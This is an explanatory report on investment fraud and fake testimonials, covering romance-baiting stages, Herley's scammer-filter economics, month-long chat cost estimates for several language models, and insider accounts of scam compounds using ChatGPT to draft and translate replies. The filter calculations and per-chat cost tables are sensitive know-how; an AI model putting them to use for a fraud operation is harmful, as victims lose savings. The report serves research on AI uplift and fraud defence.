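# Language models in investment fraud and fake testimonials: costs, detection and the evidence of uplift

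## How investment fraud and fake testimonials work

Investment fraud means persuading people to put money into a scheme or trading platform that is fake or that the fraudster controls. It causes larger reported losses than any other type of crime in complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts these losses at $8.6 billion in 2025, most of it through schemes that used cryptocurrency, a form of digital money whose owners can be hard to trace. The FBI attributes the cryptocurrency schemes largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia, which run them from scam compounds, guarded sites where many workers, often trafficked, talk to the victims.

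Investment fraudsters talk to people, for an hour or for months, until the victims send the money themselves, so little of the work requires breaking into a computer. They also use reviews, comments, success stories and screenshots of profits to make it look as if other people have already gained. Posting such endorsements in bulk is called testimonial spam. Writing all this used to take many people. Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write and converse on request, can now do much of it. How much that matters depends on uplift, the extra harm or profit that AI causes compared with what the same people would have managed without it. Estimating uplift therefore requires knowing how the fraud works when people do the writing.

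### Romance-baiting: hook, line and sinker

Romance-baiting is fraud that builds a friendship or romance over weeks and then steers the target into a fake investment. Its older name, "pig butchering", translates a Chinese phrase about fattening an animal for slaughter, and many researchers avoid it because it demeans victims, who are often too ashamed to report the crime. In *Fake it till you make it*, Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer (2026) studied 26 training manuals for scammers that circulate on public Telegram channels. They describe the method as a merger of older frauds, in which one invented person wins the victim's affection, as in a romance scam, and also poses as a financial expert, as in investment fraud.

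After his wife of 43 years died, Simon, who did not want his full name published, went online for company and almost at once met "Emily". Over the next few months she took $800,000 from him. Reporters from the Associated Press and the documentary programme FRONTLINE used leaked documents and cryptocurrency wallet addresses to trace the money to a compound in Myanmar, according to Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026). Simon eventually saw Emily's fake profile and hundreds of pages of chats that he had believed were encrypted.

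The people behind a profile like Emily's divide the work. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers who had worked in scam compounds, and named the scam's three stages hook, line and sinker.

In the hook, operators, the people who conduct the conversations, make first contact with strangers and filter them. An operator may text a stranger, address them by the wrong name, apologise when corrected, and keep chatting. Others make contact through dating apps or a connection request on a professional network. Oak and Shafiq (2025) interviewed 26 victims for *Hello, is this Anna?*. Many had received a wrong-number message, and six had met the scammer on Tinder, Bumble or Hinge. Operators use the small talk that follows to gather information about the target. Asyalı and colleagues found that nearly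 all the manuals that cover the whole fraud list the same five facts to collect: age, occupation, marital status, home ownership and vehicles.

Operators use the answers to judge how much money the person has and how open they are to a stranger. They look for people who are lonely, reply quickly and show little suspicion. They drop people who have little to spend, rarely answer or keep raising doubts, because the next stage takes weeks of work on each person, which is wasted if the person never pays. Simon, who is newly bereaved and has retirement savings, is the kind of person operators select.

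In the "line" stage, the operator builds trust by writing every day, asking about the target's work and family, and gradually sharing invented confidences. One trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues about playing a successful woman in her thirties from the beauty industry. Most men would ask few questions about that trade, and it made her seem not to need their money. One of the victims Oak and Shafiq interviewed remembered a man who agreed with the victim on almost everything, from politics to lifestyle. Calls were rare. Three of the 26 interviewees had spoken to the scammer by video, and one of them recognised the scammer's dress from a photograph sent earlier that day. The operator brings up investment late and casually, as a hobby or a bit of extra income.

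In those interviews, the stage lasted between 3 and 11 months. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers brought to a scam centre in Myanmar, told the Associated Press that he had four days to make each target fall in love (ABC News, *Four days to make victims fall in love*, 2026). The gap is probably partly because Oak and Shafiq spoke only to people who had paid, whereas a four-day quota applies to everyone an operator tries, most of whom presumably drop out.

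In the sinker stage, the fraudsters take the money, and low-ranking operators hand the target over to senior staff. The target opens an account on a trading site that the fraudsters control. Prices on it may match the real market, but the fraudsters choose what balance to display. First deposits in Oak and Shafiq's interviews ranged from $20 to $125, and every one appeared to grow two- to fivefold. Three people withdrew something, including one who put in $25, watched it become $100 and took it out as a gift card. The payout costs the fraudster little and gives the target what looks like proof that the profits are real.

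The scammer then announces deals that close soon and require tens of thousands of dollars. Sometimes the scammer "lends" the target part of the stake, which is only a number on the screen, and in nine of the 26 cases the scammer suggested paying with credit cards. Sixteen of the interviewees were told to pay fees or taxes before they could withdraw their money, and four paid. One asked to have the 30% "tax" deducted from a displayed balance of $250,000 and was refused, with government regulations given as the reason. After that the scammer blocks the victim and disappears, and somebody may then offer to recover the lost money for a fee, which is another fraud. Simon got such an offer from a person who promised to connect him with the Secret Service. By then he was paying back $185,000 that he had borrowed, and he owed tax on the savings he had withdrawn and lost.

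### Advertisements, investment clubs and task scams

Other frauds start without a personal relationship. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects reports of fraud from the public, found that investment scams on social media often start with an advertisement or post for a course in how to invest. Scammers who buy advertisements can use the same tools as real businesses to pick an audience by age, interests or shopping habits (FTC, 2026). In some advertisements, a celebrity or chief executive appears to recommend the scheme in a deepfake, a video or voice recording that AI has made or altered to imitate a real person.

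A lawsuit that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, filed in December 2025 describes one such operation from start to finish. Bloomberg Law's *Fake Crypto Platforms, WhatsApp Clubs Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, seven companies took at least $14 million from American investors. Their advertisements, many with deepfakes of well-known financial professionals, drew people into "investment clubs" on WhatsApp. The cybersecurity news site The Record reports that fake professors commented on the economy in these clubs, while invented members posted doctored screenshots of successful trades. Once people trusted the club, its leaders sent them to fake cryptocurrency platforms. The operation used AI to produce material such as the deepfakes, but it also used AI as bait, promising profits from AI-generated trading tips. That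 promise can attract investors whether or not AI actually generated the tips, so the word "AI" in a complaint is weak evidence of uplift.

A romance-baiting operator has to answer each target separately, while the clubs can stage one discussion for everyone in a group chat. Scammers also combine the two approaches. The FBI notes that people who first hear from a scammer by text or on a dating app often end up in an investment group as well.

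Task scams are disguised as jobs. An unexpected message offers online work, such as liking videos or rating product images in an app, often in sets of forty. The app displays a growing commission, and many people receive small payouts early on. Then, as the FTC (2024) explains, the worker must deposit money to "charge up" the account before the next set, or lose the earnings shown in the app. The worker doesn't get the deposit back. Fake trading sites work in the same way, with an invented balance, a small real payout and a reason to pay in before taking anything out, but losses from task scams tend to be smaller. The Better Business Bureau, which takes complaints from consumers, found a median loss of $1,000 across employment scams in general, in a study covered by Northern Kentucky Tribune's *BBB study shows online employment scams are rising sharply*.

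### Where the testimonials come in

In all these frauds, the fraudster has to convince a stranger that a nonexistent profit is real. At some point most people want to hear from somebody who has made money, and fraudsters have several ways to provide a person who claims to have done so.

Some testimonials are aimed at one person. Five of the people Oak and Shafiq interviewed had seen emails or message screenshots that confirmed somebody's returns, and some received the phone numbers and email addresses of supposed investors who would act as references. One trusted a scammer because several other LinkedIn profiles, which also looked real, praised his skill at reading the market.

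Some fake testimonials come through group chats. The FTC describes WhatsApp chats full of "successful investors" who share glowing but false stories. In task scams, scammers often bring in a group chat when a worker hesitates to make a deposit, and "experienced" colleagues there say how well it went for them.

Public testimonials reach people the fraudster has not yet met. They include favourable reviews of the fake broker and comment threads under a video or post in which many accounts thank the same "adviser" by name. They may also reassure people who check for fraud. The FTC tells consumers to search for an unfamiliar company's name with the word "scam" or "complaint", but that search may turn up pages of invented praise.

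Ordinary fake product reviews serve a different purpose. A seller of phone chargers who buys five-star reviews wants to raise an average rating, so the number of reviews matters and each one can be short and dull. The charger usually exists, and the customer pays once, can see what arrived, and can post an angry review the same week. Even in shopping scams, where most people who reported to the FTC said the goods never came, victims soon know that something is wrong and have usually lost the price of one order.

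Investment fraud can take longer to notice than shopping fraud because there is no missing delivery to alert the victim, and the account appears to be growing. Victims have no cause to complain until they first seriously try to withdraw money, perhaps months later, so the honest reviews that would warn others come late. Testimonials also have to persuade victims to keep paying increasing amounts, which is a reason to make them longer and more personal, or to have a person behind them who answers questions. Many of these testimonials appear in private chats that review sites cannot monitor, so a shopping platform's count of deleted reviews is only loose evidence about investment fraud.

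### What a campaign needs

The conversations depend on a supply chain, much of which is cheap. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the identity documents used to open accounts cost $70 to $100, and one trafficked worker had heard that a replica trading site, with source code and a mobile version, sold for a little over $200. Specialised teams handle chat, fake customer support, the platform and the money. The table lists the main inputs and marks those a language model can produce.

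| Input | What it includes | Can a language model produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contact data | Databases of potential victims, bought or compiled; details gathered in early chat | No, though it can sort what targets reveal |
| Accounts | Social media, dating and messaging profiles, often under purchased identities | Only the profile text and posts |
| Text | Greetings, daily chat, translation, advertisements, testimonials, customer support replies | Yes |
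| Images and video | Photographs of the persona, profit screenshots, celebrity endorsements, face-swapped calls | Mostly a task for image, voice and video generators |
| Platform | Fake trading site or app, domain name, hosting | In part: code and help pages |
| Labour | Operators, trainers, supervisors, senior staff who close the deal | In part: the operators' writing |
| Payment channels | Cryptocurrency wallets, bank accounts, cards | No |
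| Laundering | Chains of transactions that hide where money came from | No |

Insiders reported that operators already use ChatGPT to polish drafts, translate and suggest replies, but that the senior staff who run the sinker stage are still human. A language model cannot supply the inputs in the bottom two rows, and investigators can target those inputs whether a person or a model writes the messages. The Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* lists actions including the seizure of 503 scam websites and the freezing of $700 million in cryptocurrency. A replacement site costs about $200, so the frozen money is probably the larger loss.

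Scammers already used scripts before language models arrived. A Malaysian trafficked to a compound in Myawaddy, Myanmar, told Gressel and colleagues that workers there had scripted dialogues to copy and paste, and were trained to give targets "emotional value". Sending the same opening message to ten thousand people already cost almost nothing. The expensive part was writing replies to suit each person, in that person's language, every day for weeks. The FBI describes AI being used for this, quickly generating thousands of conversations that look different to each prospective victim. A model that drafts such replies could save operators time or persuade more targets to pay, but evidence for one effect does not establish the other.

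## Economic models: what cheaper conversation should change

Fraudsters decide whom to pursue partly by what a conversation costs. If language models lower that cost, the effect should be to change whom fraudsters pursue as well as how much they spend. A simple economic model can predict the direction of that change and, under stated assumptions, its size, but it cannot establish that any fraudster has behaved differently.

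The most useful model came out of Microsoft's research division a decade before ChatGPT. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) set out to explain why emails that offer strangers a share of a hidden fortune so often mention Nigeria. In one online catalogue of these emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named another West African country. By 2011 the scam was so well known that Google suggested "Nigerian Scam" to people who typed "Nigeria". Scammers make up the rest of the story, so they could just as easily claim to write from Portugal, and more people would presumably reply.

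### Why scammers drive people away

As in romance-baiting, the expensive part is answering the people who reply, and many of them grow suspicious along the way and never pay. For the scammer each of them is a false positive, a target who takes up time and yields nothing. Herley argues that scammers therefore want replies only from the people most likely to pay, and that the first email does the sorting. The argument needs five quantities:

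- *d* is the share of viable targets, people who would pay if the scammer pursued them, among everyone contacted.
- *t* is the share of viable people who get through the scammer's filter.
- *f* is the share of non-viable people who get through it.
- *G* is the net take from a viable target, after the cost of pursuing that person.
- *C* is the cost of pursuing a non-viable one.

A filter is anything that makes people drop out before the expensive part begins, such as the wording of an email or an operator's early questions about jobs and houses. The expected profit per person contacted is

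d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C

The first term is the money from viable targets who get through, and the second is the effort put into everyone else who gets through.

Suppose the scammer loosens the filter slightly, perhaps by making the story more believable. The share of viable people who get through rises by a small amount, dt, and the share of non-viable people by another, df. (In dt and df, the letter d only means "a small change in".) The looser filter brings in an extra d·G·dt per person contacted and costs an extra (1 − d)·C·df. Loosening pays until the two amounts are equal, so the best filter is the one where

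dt/df = ((1 − d)/d) · (C/G)

The left side describes the next people the scammer would let in. It is the share of all viable people they make up, divided by the share of all non-viable people they make up. It falls as the filter loosens, because the most promising people get through first. The right side is the lowest ratio the scammer can accept. If viable people are rare or conversation is expensive, the right side is large, and the scammer has to keep the filter tight and turn away many people who would have paid. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if d is greater than C/(G + C). If one person in a hundred is viable, the gain from each viable person has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failed attempt.

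This is why an implausible opening can be profitable. A story about West African millions puts off people who have seen it before, look it up or ask a relative, so the few who still answer are unusually likely to send money. Herley argues that a more believable email would bring more replies and more victims but less profit, because so many of the extra repliers would take up weeks of work and then refuse to pay.

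The catalogue fits this explanation but does not confirm it, because it does not record why scammers wrote the emails as they did. They may have copied a text that had worked for others. Herley also doubts that scammers know their own d, G and C, which they can learn only by trial and error. Perhaps those who choose badly lose money and stop, while those who remain behave roughly as if they had used the formula.

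### A worked example

Suppose a scammer contacts 100,000 people, of whom 100 (0.1%) are viable and worth $20,000 each. The scammer can choose a strict filter, which lets through 50% of viable people and 0.2% of the others, or a loose one, which lets through 80% and 5%. The table also shows what happens if the scammer pursues everyone. All the numbers are invented to show the mechanism.

| Filter | Victims | Non-viable people pursued | Profit if C = $200 | Profit if C = $2 |
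|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | about 200 | $960,000 | $1.00 million |
| Loose | 80 | about 5,000 | $601,000 | $1.59 million |
| None | 100 | 99,900 | a loss of $18 million | $1.80 million |

When a wasted conversation costs $200, the strict filter is more profitable, because the loose one lets in about 4,800 more people who never pay. At $2, those extra conversations cost so little that the loose filter is more profitable. A 99% fall in the cost of conversation therefore raises the number of victims by 60%, from 50 to 80.

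Most of the gain comes from new victims rather than lower costs. A scammer who kept the strict filter would make only about $40,000 more than before. The other $590,000 comes from 30 people whom the strict filter would have turned away. The scammer switches early, once C drops below about $125 and the loose filter becomes more profitable. After that, the same people become victims until C reaches about $4, when it pays to pursue everyone. In practice most strangers never answer, so the scammer can't pursue everyone. Once the scammer has reached all 100 viable people, cheaper conversation can't produce more victims without more contacts or something that makes more people viable.

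The number of conversations grows much faster than the harm. The scammer talks to about 250 people with the strict filter and about 5,075 with the loose one, which is 20 times as many conversations for 1.6 times as many victims. A platform that measured the uplift from this change by counting scam chats would greatly overstate it.

The effect of a fall in C depends on how selective the scammer had to be before it. Herley calculates this for a scammer who, when shown one viable and one non-viable person, identifies the viable one 90% of the time. The left column is the right side of the formula for the best filter, which is proportional to C.

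| Worst acceptable dt/df | Share of viable people the scammer pursues |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.19% |
| 100 | 5.2% |
| 11 | 34% |
| 1 | 82% |

Each step down the table shows the effect of a roughly tenfold fall in the cost of conversation. The first step multiplies the number of victims by 27, the second by six to seven, and the third by 2.4. So cheaper conversation should help scammers most in frauds where they now have to reject nearly everyone, either because few people would fall for the fraud or because each victim yields little. It should help least where scammers already find most of the people who would pay.

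Nobody knows where romance-baiting lies on this scale. Victims can describe what happened to them, but someone an operator dropped after three days has no loss to report, even if they would have paid. The worked example assumes the strict filter finds half the viable people. If real operators find 5% of them, there is far more room for growth.

Better sorting can matter as much as cheaper talk. At a worst acceptable ratio of 100, a scammer who can tell the two groups apart 95% of the time instead of 90% pursues 21% of viable people instead of 5%. Herley thinks that very accurate sorting is out of reach for rare victims, because learning to recognise them takes many examples and criminals don't share their results with competitors. That argument is weaker for scam compounds, which employ hundreds of people who report to the same managers, and scam manuals already list the facts worth collecting.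 In romance-baiting, unlike the email scam, the first message is plausible and the operator filters people afterwards, in conversation. A language model that handles this early chat reduces the cost of filtering, which the formula leaves out.

### From form letters to chatbots

A few months after ChatGPT came out, the computer security specialists Schneier and Raghavan (2023) applied this reasoning to it in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, an essay that also appeared on Schneier on Security as *LLMs and Phishing*. They argue that the popular experiment of testing whether ChatGPT writes better scam emails misses the real risk, because scammers can get enough replies but are limited by the work of persuading the people who reply. A chatbot can do that work day and night in any language, and one person with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of scams at once. Chatbots'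 tendency to make things up confidently, a serious fault in most uses, would even help when a target asks an unexpected question.

In Herley's terms, this is a prediction that C will fall. The essay also contains the prediction that a subtle and flexible scammer can fool many more people than the story of a Nigerian king ever could. That would raise d, the share of people who are viable targets. The two predictions need separate evidence because their effects differ. In the worked example, cutting C from $200 to $2 raises the number of victims from 50 to 80, and then doubling d raises it to 160. Price lists can help estimate C, but only tests on people can show whether d has changed.

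Schneier and Raghavan expect language models to make scams "more profitable than ever". That may be true for the first scammers to use them, but the formula describes one scammer with no competitors. If thousands of scammers use chatbots, they approach the same viable people, who can lose their savings only once, and everyone else gets used to friendly strangers with investment tips. Herley lists competition as one reason a scammer may find fewer victims than expected. Herley (2016) adds in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that attacks on millions of people are hard to hide, so they alert defenders and attract rivals. Total losses could then rise while the typical scammer's profit falls.

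That paper also distinguishes scalable attacks, where doubling the number of targets barely raises the cost, from non-scalable ones, where the cost grows in proportion to the number of targets. The Nigerian email scam starts as a scalable mailing and becomes non-scalable when people reply. Conversation with a language model is still non-scalable because each target adds some cost, though very little. Many testimonials were already scalable, since a fake review or an investment club's staged group chat costs the same whether ten people read it or ten thousand. Cheaper text should therefore change public testimonials less than emails in which an invented investor answers a particular target's questions.

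The model also yields predictions about who becomes a victim and who becomes a scammer:

**Poorer targets become worth pursuing.** With the strict filter, the scammer in the example pursues about four non-viable people for every victim. Each victim has to yield about $800 to cover them at $200 each, but only about $8 at $2 each. Operators who now drop people with little to spend would no longer have a reason to. In *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) made a similar argument about spear phishing, which uses personal details to trick a chosen target into giving away information. Because wealth is concentrated, attackers who pay for hours of work on each target focus on the richest, and cheaper personalisation lets them pursue poorer ones. Hazell estimated that Claude could write 1,000 such emails for $10 in under two hours, but this covers only opening messages, which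 were never the expensive part of investment fraud.

**Lower costs could help small operations survive bad luck.** Herley imagines a scammer with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in 1,000. This is profitable on average if each success brings in more than $20,000, but the scammer has a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. A scammer with a tight budget must therefore be much more selective than the formula for the best filter requires. If an attempt cost $2, the same $10,000 would pay for 5,000 attempts, and the chance of finding no victim would fall below 1%. Large compounds can already survive a run of failures this long, so the change would mostly help newcomers.

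**Wasting scammers' time stops working.** Some people answer scam emails only to keep the sender busy. Herley proposed doing this deliberately and at scale, since each fake victim lowers d. In the example, 1,000 impostors who got through the filter would cost the scammer $200,000 at the old price and $2,000 at the new one.

### What a month of chat costs

AI companies charge for text by the token, a unit that averages about three quarters of an English word. They charge separately for the text a language model reads and the text it writes. Reading makes up most of the bill in a long chat, because for every reply the language model has to go through the invented person's biography, a summary of earlier days and the latest messages again. The following estimate covers one conversation that lasts a month and rests on these assumptions:

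- The language model writes 50 replies a day for 30 days, or 1,500 replies.
- Each reply has about 20 words, or 30 tokens. (In their own chat experiment, Gressel and colleagues had a language model write messages of 10 to 30 words.)
- The language model reads 5,000 tokens before each reply. Over the month it therefore reads 7.5 million tokens and writes 45,000.
- It does no hidden reasoning and produces no images or speech.
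- The fraudster pays the list price.

Companies charge less for text that the language model has recently read, called cached text. The lower estimate assumes that 4,000 of the 5,000 tokens get this discount each time, and it ignores Anthropic's surcharge for storing them. The true cost is probably between the two estimates, because stored text expires if the target takes too long to answer.

OpenAI publishes the prices of GPT-6 Sol and its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives those of Anthropic's leading public model. The price of GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the table, comes from a blog post by the technology company Yotta Labs (2026). For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the table uses the price Anthropic listed in October 2025. The text below the table explains the last column.

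| Language model | Price per million tokens, read / written | One month of chat | With cached text | Break-even cost of an operator with 30 chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.77 | not estimated | $23 a month |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $7.73 | $2.33 | $70 to $232 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $15.45 | $4.65 | $140 to $464 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $61.80 | $15.00 | $450 to $1,854 |
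| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $77.25 | $23.25 | $698 to $2,318 |

The choice of language model changes the cost by a factor of 100, probably more than any other assumption would. For example, if GPT-6 Sol wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before every reply, the month would cost $7.50 more. Without cached text, the $2 in the worked example would pay for about four days of chat with GPT-6 Sol, which seems reasonable for a person who loses interest early.

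Compounds don't publish their payrolls, so the table gives a break-even cost, which is the monthly spending on an operator above which a language model would be cheaper. Gressel and colleagues describe operators who manage dozens of conversations at the same time. For an operator who handles 30, the break-even cost is what the model would cost at list price for 30 conversations a month. The compound's spending includes food, lodging, guards, protection from local authorities and whatever it paid the trafficker. A trafficked worker may earn little or nothing, and compounds recover part of their costs by charging workers inflated prices for amenities. One insider received a bill for "breathing seaside air".

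Insiders who spoke to Gressel and colleagues considered trafficked labour cheaper than paying AI companies for automated access. That is still believable for the most capable language models, since a compound could easily keep a captive worker for less than the estimated $1,800 a month. It is hard to believe for GPT-6 Luna, because the estimated $23 would barely feed a person for a month. Prices have also been falling. Claude Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than its predecessor, and Yotta Labs reports that GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out in September 2026 at half the price of the versions they replaced. The estimates exclude the costs of the surrounding software, the staff who supervise the language model and replacements for accounts that AI companies close. They also assume that the cheapest language models could hold a stranger's interest for a month, which can't be determined from prices.

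### The inputs that stay scarce

Making conversation free would cut a fraud operation's total spending only by the share s that goes to conversation. If s is 30%, the same fraud would still cost 70% of what it did, and a fixed budget would pay for at most 1/(1 − s), or about 1.43, times as much fraud.

The staffing of one compound gives an upper limit for s. In a division of about 300 people in Myanmar, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff worked on the hook and line stages, which consist almost entirely of chat. If every worker cost the same and the division had no other expenses, s would be 87%, and a fixed budget would go nearly eight times as far. But the remaining 13% include the managers, who surely cost more than captive workers. If everyone in that 13% cost five times as much as a chat worker, and staff made up half of all spending, s would be 29% and the budget would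 go 1.4 times as far. Both assumptions are guesses, but they show that s could be far below 87%.

This limit applies to savings on a fraud of a given size. In the worked example, most of the extra profit came from pursuing more people, which also requires more of the other inputs, such as accounts. Suppose an account under a bought identity costs $100 and lasts for 20 conversations before the platform closes it. That adds $5 to the cost of each conversation, more than twice the $2 for the text. With C at $7, the loose filter is still more profitable than the strict one, but pursuing everybody is no longer the most profitable choice. A platform that closes accounts faster raises C, however cheap the text becomes.

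Spam is almost free to send, but so few people respond that even a hundredth of a cent per message can decide whether a campaign makes money. In 2008 computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to send spam, and changed the links in some of the emails to lead to harmless copies of the advertised sites. Over 26 days, nearly 350 million emails for an online pharmacy led to 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,700 in total, or one purchase for every 12 million emails. At the going rate of about $80 per million emails, a customer of a spam service would have paid more than $25,000 to send them. The researchers concluded that the campaign probably made sense only because Storm's owners were advertising for themselves. The response rate is a poor guide to investment fraud, though, because the spam led to a web page where nobody could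 persuade hesitant visitors through conversation, which language models make cheap.

By 2011, researchers had also traced the payments behind spam by buying the goods it advertised. They identified the bank that received the payment for 76 purchases, and found only 13 banks. Three of them handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Everything else was easy to replace, since a web address cost under a dollar in bulk and thousands of companies would host a site. A new bank account for card payments took days or weeks to arrange, and the researchers found only one new bank in another four months of buying. They proposed that banks in Western countries refuse to settle these payments, which would have cut off the whole trade without any email filtering.

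Bank fraud has a similar bottleneck. Herley explains that banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves with stolen passwords need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on by an irreversible method. Each mule can usually make only one or two transfers. The supply of mules therefore limits how much thieves can steal, and stolen passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts.

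Investment fraud avoids part of this problem, so it stands to gain more from cheap conversation than spam or password theft does. The victims move the money themselves, often in cryptocurrency that no bank can call back. The money still has to be laundered, and each additional victim adds to the amount. If launderers have spare capacity, extra conversations lead directly to extra losses. If they don't, they can charge more, which lowers G.

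A fall in G could more than offset the scammer's savings from cheaper conversation. Suppose higher laundering fees and frozen wallets cut the scammer's net take in the worked example from $20,000 per victim to $10,000. Even with conversation at $2 and the best choice of filter, the profit would be about $800,000, less than the $960,000 the scammer made when every wasted conversation cost $200.

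## Accounts from scam workers and AI companies

Finding out whether fraudsters use language models requires accounts from people who have seen them at work, because prices show only what the models would cost. Former scam workers know how their office ran until they left. AI companies can read what scammers typed into their products, but they rarely learn whether a target paid.

### Interviews with 145 insiders

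Gressel and colleagues conducted their interviews between 2022 and 2025 and presented the study at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They found the 145 insiders through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts in the region, and five victims through a Chinese peer-support group. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of whom had survived trafficking. The other 30 had senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, compound manager, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers took detailed notes instead of recording the interviews, to protect the interviewees.

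They then sorted the notes into themes, such as the use of translation tools or the handover of targets between teams. Two researchers did this separately for the same set of interviews. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another careful reader would therefore probably find the same themes in the notes. The interviewees could still be wrong, especially about things they knew only second-hand. One, for example, had only heard from a supervisor that AI was making the scripts more convincing.

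The researchers spoke only to people who were physically safe and well enough to take part, so workers still trapped in a compound are mostly missing, which makes the workforce look less coerced than it was. People who took the job willingly and had no complaints had less reason to contact a charity, and missing them makes the workforce look more coerced. There is no obvious reason why either gap would change what people said about software.

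The study's most quoted finding is that 87% of staff in a 300-person Myanmar division, or about 260 people, worked on the hook and line stages. The remaining 13% handled the sinker stage, strategy, money laundering and technical systems. Survivors sketched the division's floor plans, and personnel staff confirmed how many people worked in each area.

In their summary, Gressel and colleagues describe 87% of scam labour as "readily susceptible to automation". The figure comes from one division, and applying it to scam labour in general is a large step, since they identified more than 500 suspected scam sites in four countries. It also counts workers by the stage they work on, regardless of their tasks. Hook and line workers register accounts under purchased identities, send photographs and sometimes appear on camera, none of which a language model can do alone. So 87% is better read as the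 share of one division's staff whose work is mainly chat.

The evidence for the division of labour itself is broader, because 127 of the 145 insiders described a hierarchy with systematic handovers. One worker had to make targets believe in a future family together and then pass the account to another team, without knowing how that team took the money.

### How operators used ChatGPT

In late 2024 the researchers added questions about AI and put them to 34 insiders. All 34 said people in their operation used ChatGPT every day. The table shows how common the main uses of AI were. Gressel and colleagues give ranges rather than exact counts.

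| Use of AI | Share of the 34 who reported it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Language tools | At least 75% | Polishing drafts, translating, drafting replies from the chat so far |
| Altered or generated faces and voices | At least 75% | Short face-swapped video calls, matching photographs of the persona |
| Automation pilots | Under 35% | Varied opening messages, shared collections of instructions, one operator answering several targets at once with drafted replies |

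Operators usually copied the target's messages into ChatGPT by hand, asked for a translation or a reply in a certain tone, and pasted the result back into the chat. They did this in languages including Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. One insider, who spoke no English, said, "It is all ChatGPT now". Managers told workers to avoid Chinese companies' language models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government, which may help explain why American companies see so much of this activity.

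The 34 were not a random sample, and some may have come from the same compound. In a random sample, a result of 34 out of 34 would mean, with 95% confidence, that at least 92% of scam workers at the time would have said the same. Even without random sampling, it would be hard to find 34 users in a row if the practice were rare. Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan survivor outside the study, also describes it. He expected a customer service job in Bangkok but spent four months in the KK Park compound in Myanmar, where he saw scammers use AI, according to Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used 'to Help Scammers Do Their Thing'* (2025).

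Automation was much more limited. Insiders described bots sending the first greeting and people taking over once somebody answered. In the last year of their work, Gressel and colleagues heard of more automation early in the line stage, but nobody told them of a language model running that whole stage or a whole scam. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle because trafficked workers were cheaper than automated access to a model.

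The interviews are good evidence that compounds still relied on people in 2025, but they are poor evidence about fraudsters who never had a compound, such as the one person with a laptop and a chatbot whom Schneier and Raghavan imagined. A fraudster working alone has no workers whom the study could have interviewed.

Senior staff handled the sinker stage themselves. According to the insiders, it requires improvisation, a feel for the target's mood and control of the fake trading platform, and a mistake can waste weeks of earlier work. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep doing this stage even if the others are automated. For now, automating it would also save little labour because few targets get that far, while one clumsy message could lose a deposit of tens of thousands of dollars. This gives managers a reason to be cautious, but it is little evidence of whether a language model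 could do the work.

The workers' accounts do not show how much ChatGPT adds to scam income. An AI specialist in one syndicate told the researchers in November 2024 that language models saved time and made scripts more convincing, but no one quoted in the study compared income before and after adopting them. Testing whether a model wins more trust than a person requires experiments, such as the seven-day chat study that Gressel and colleagues ran alongside the interviews.

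### What reporters and the UN found in 2026

In July 2026 the UN's migration agency reported a sharp rise in the number of people trafficked into scam centres, according to The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026). As many as 300,000 people work in the centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, and many answered false advertisements for well-paid jobs that asked for educated English speakers.

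If language models were replacing operators on a large scale, recruiters should by now need fewer operators. The rise is therefore evidence against rapid replacement, but it may partly reflect easier counting. Cambodia began a year-long crackdown on compounds in July 2025 that left thousands of workers stranded, and aid agencies can count people more easily once they are outside the compounds. A rise in recruitment is also compatible with high uplift, because if ChatGPT helps each operator bring in more money, hiring another operator becomes more profitable.

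Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, the trafficked worker who had four days to make each target fall in love, typically chatted with more than 100 people in a shift, according to the Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026). Records he smuggled out of the compound list some 50,000 targets from at least 17 countries in one month. That is more than 1,600 a day, so most can't have received much more than a greeting. The cost estimate in the previous section assumed 30 conversations per operator. If an operator really keeps up 100, a language model would have to cost less than a third as much to compete.

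Koorimannil's account is part of an investigation by the Associated Press and FRONTLINE. According to the Associated Press' *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*, the reporters had tens of thousands of leaked files, videos and photographs from scam centres, interviewed three dozen current and former scammers and 58 victims, and analysed the misuse of AI with C4ADS, a non-profit that studies illicit networks. They found that scammers had used AI models, mainly ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, to build software for working in dozens of languages, monitoring workers and targeting victims, according to FOX LA's summary, *How US tech is being used globally to scam Americans of billions*.

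This goes beyond the copying and pasting that Gressel and colleagues heard about. An operator who pastes messages into ChatGPT needs it for every reply, whereas a program that ChatGPT helped to write may keep running after OpenAI closes the account. Leaked files are also better evidence of what software a compound had than memory is, but they don't show how many workers used the software or whether it brought in more money.

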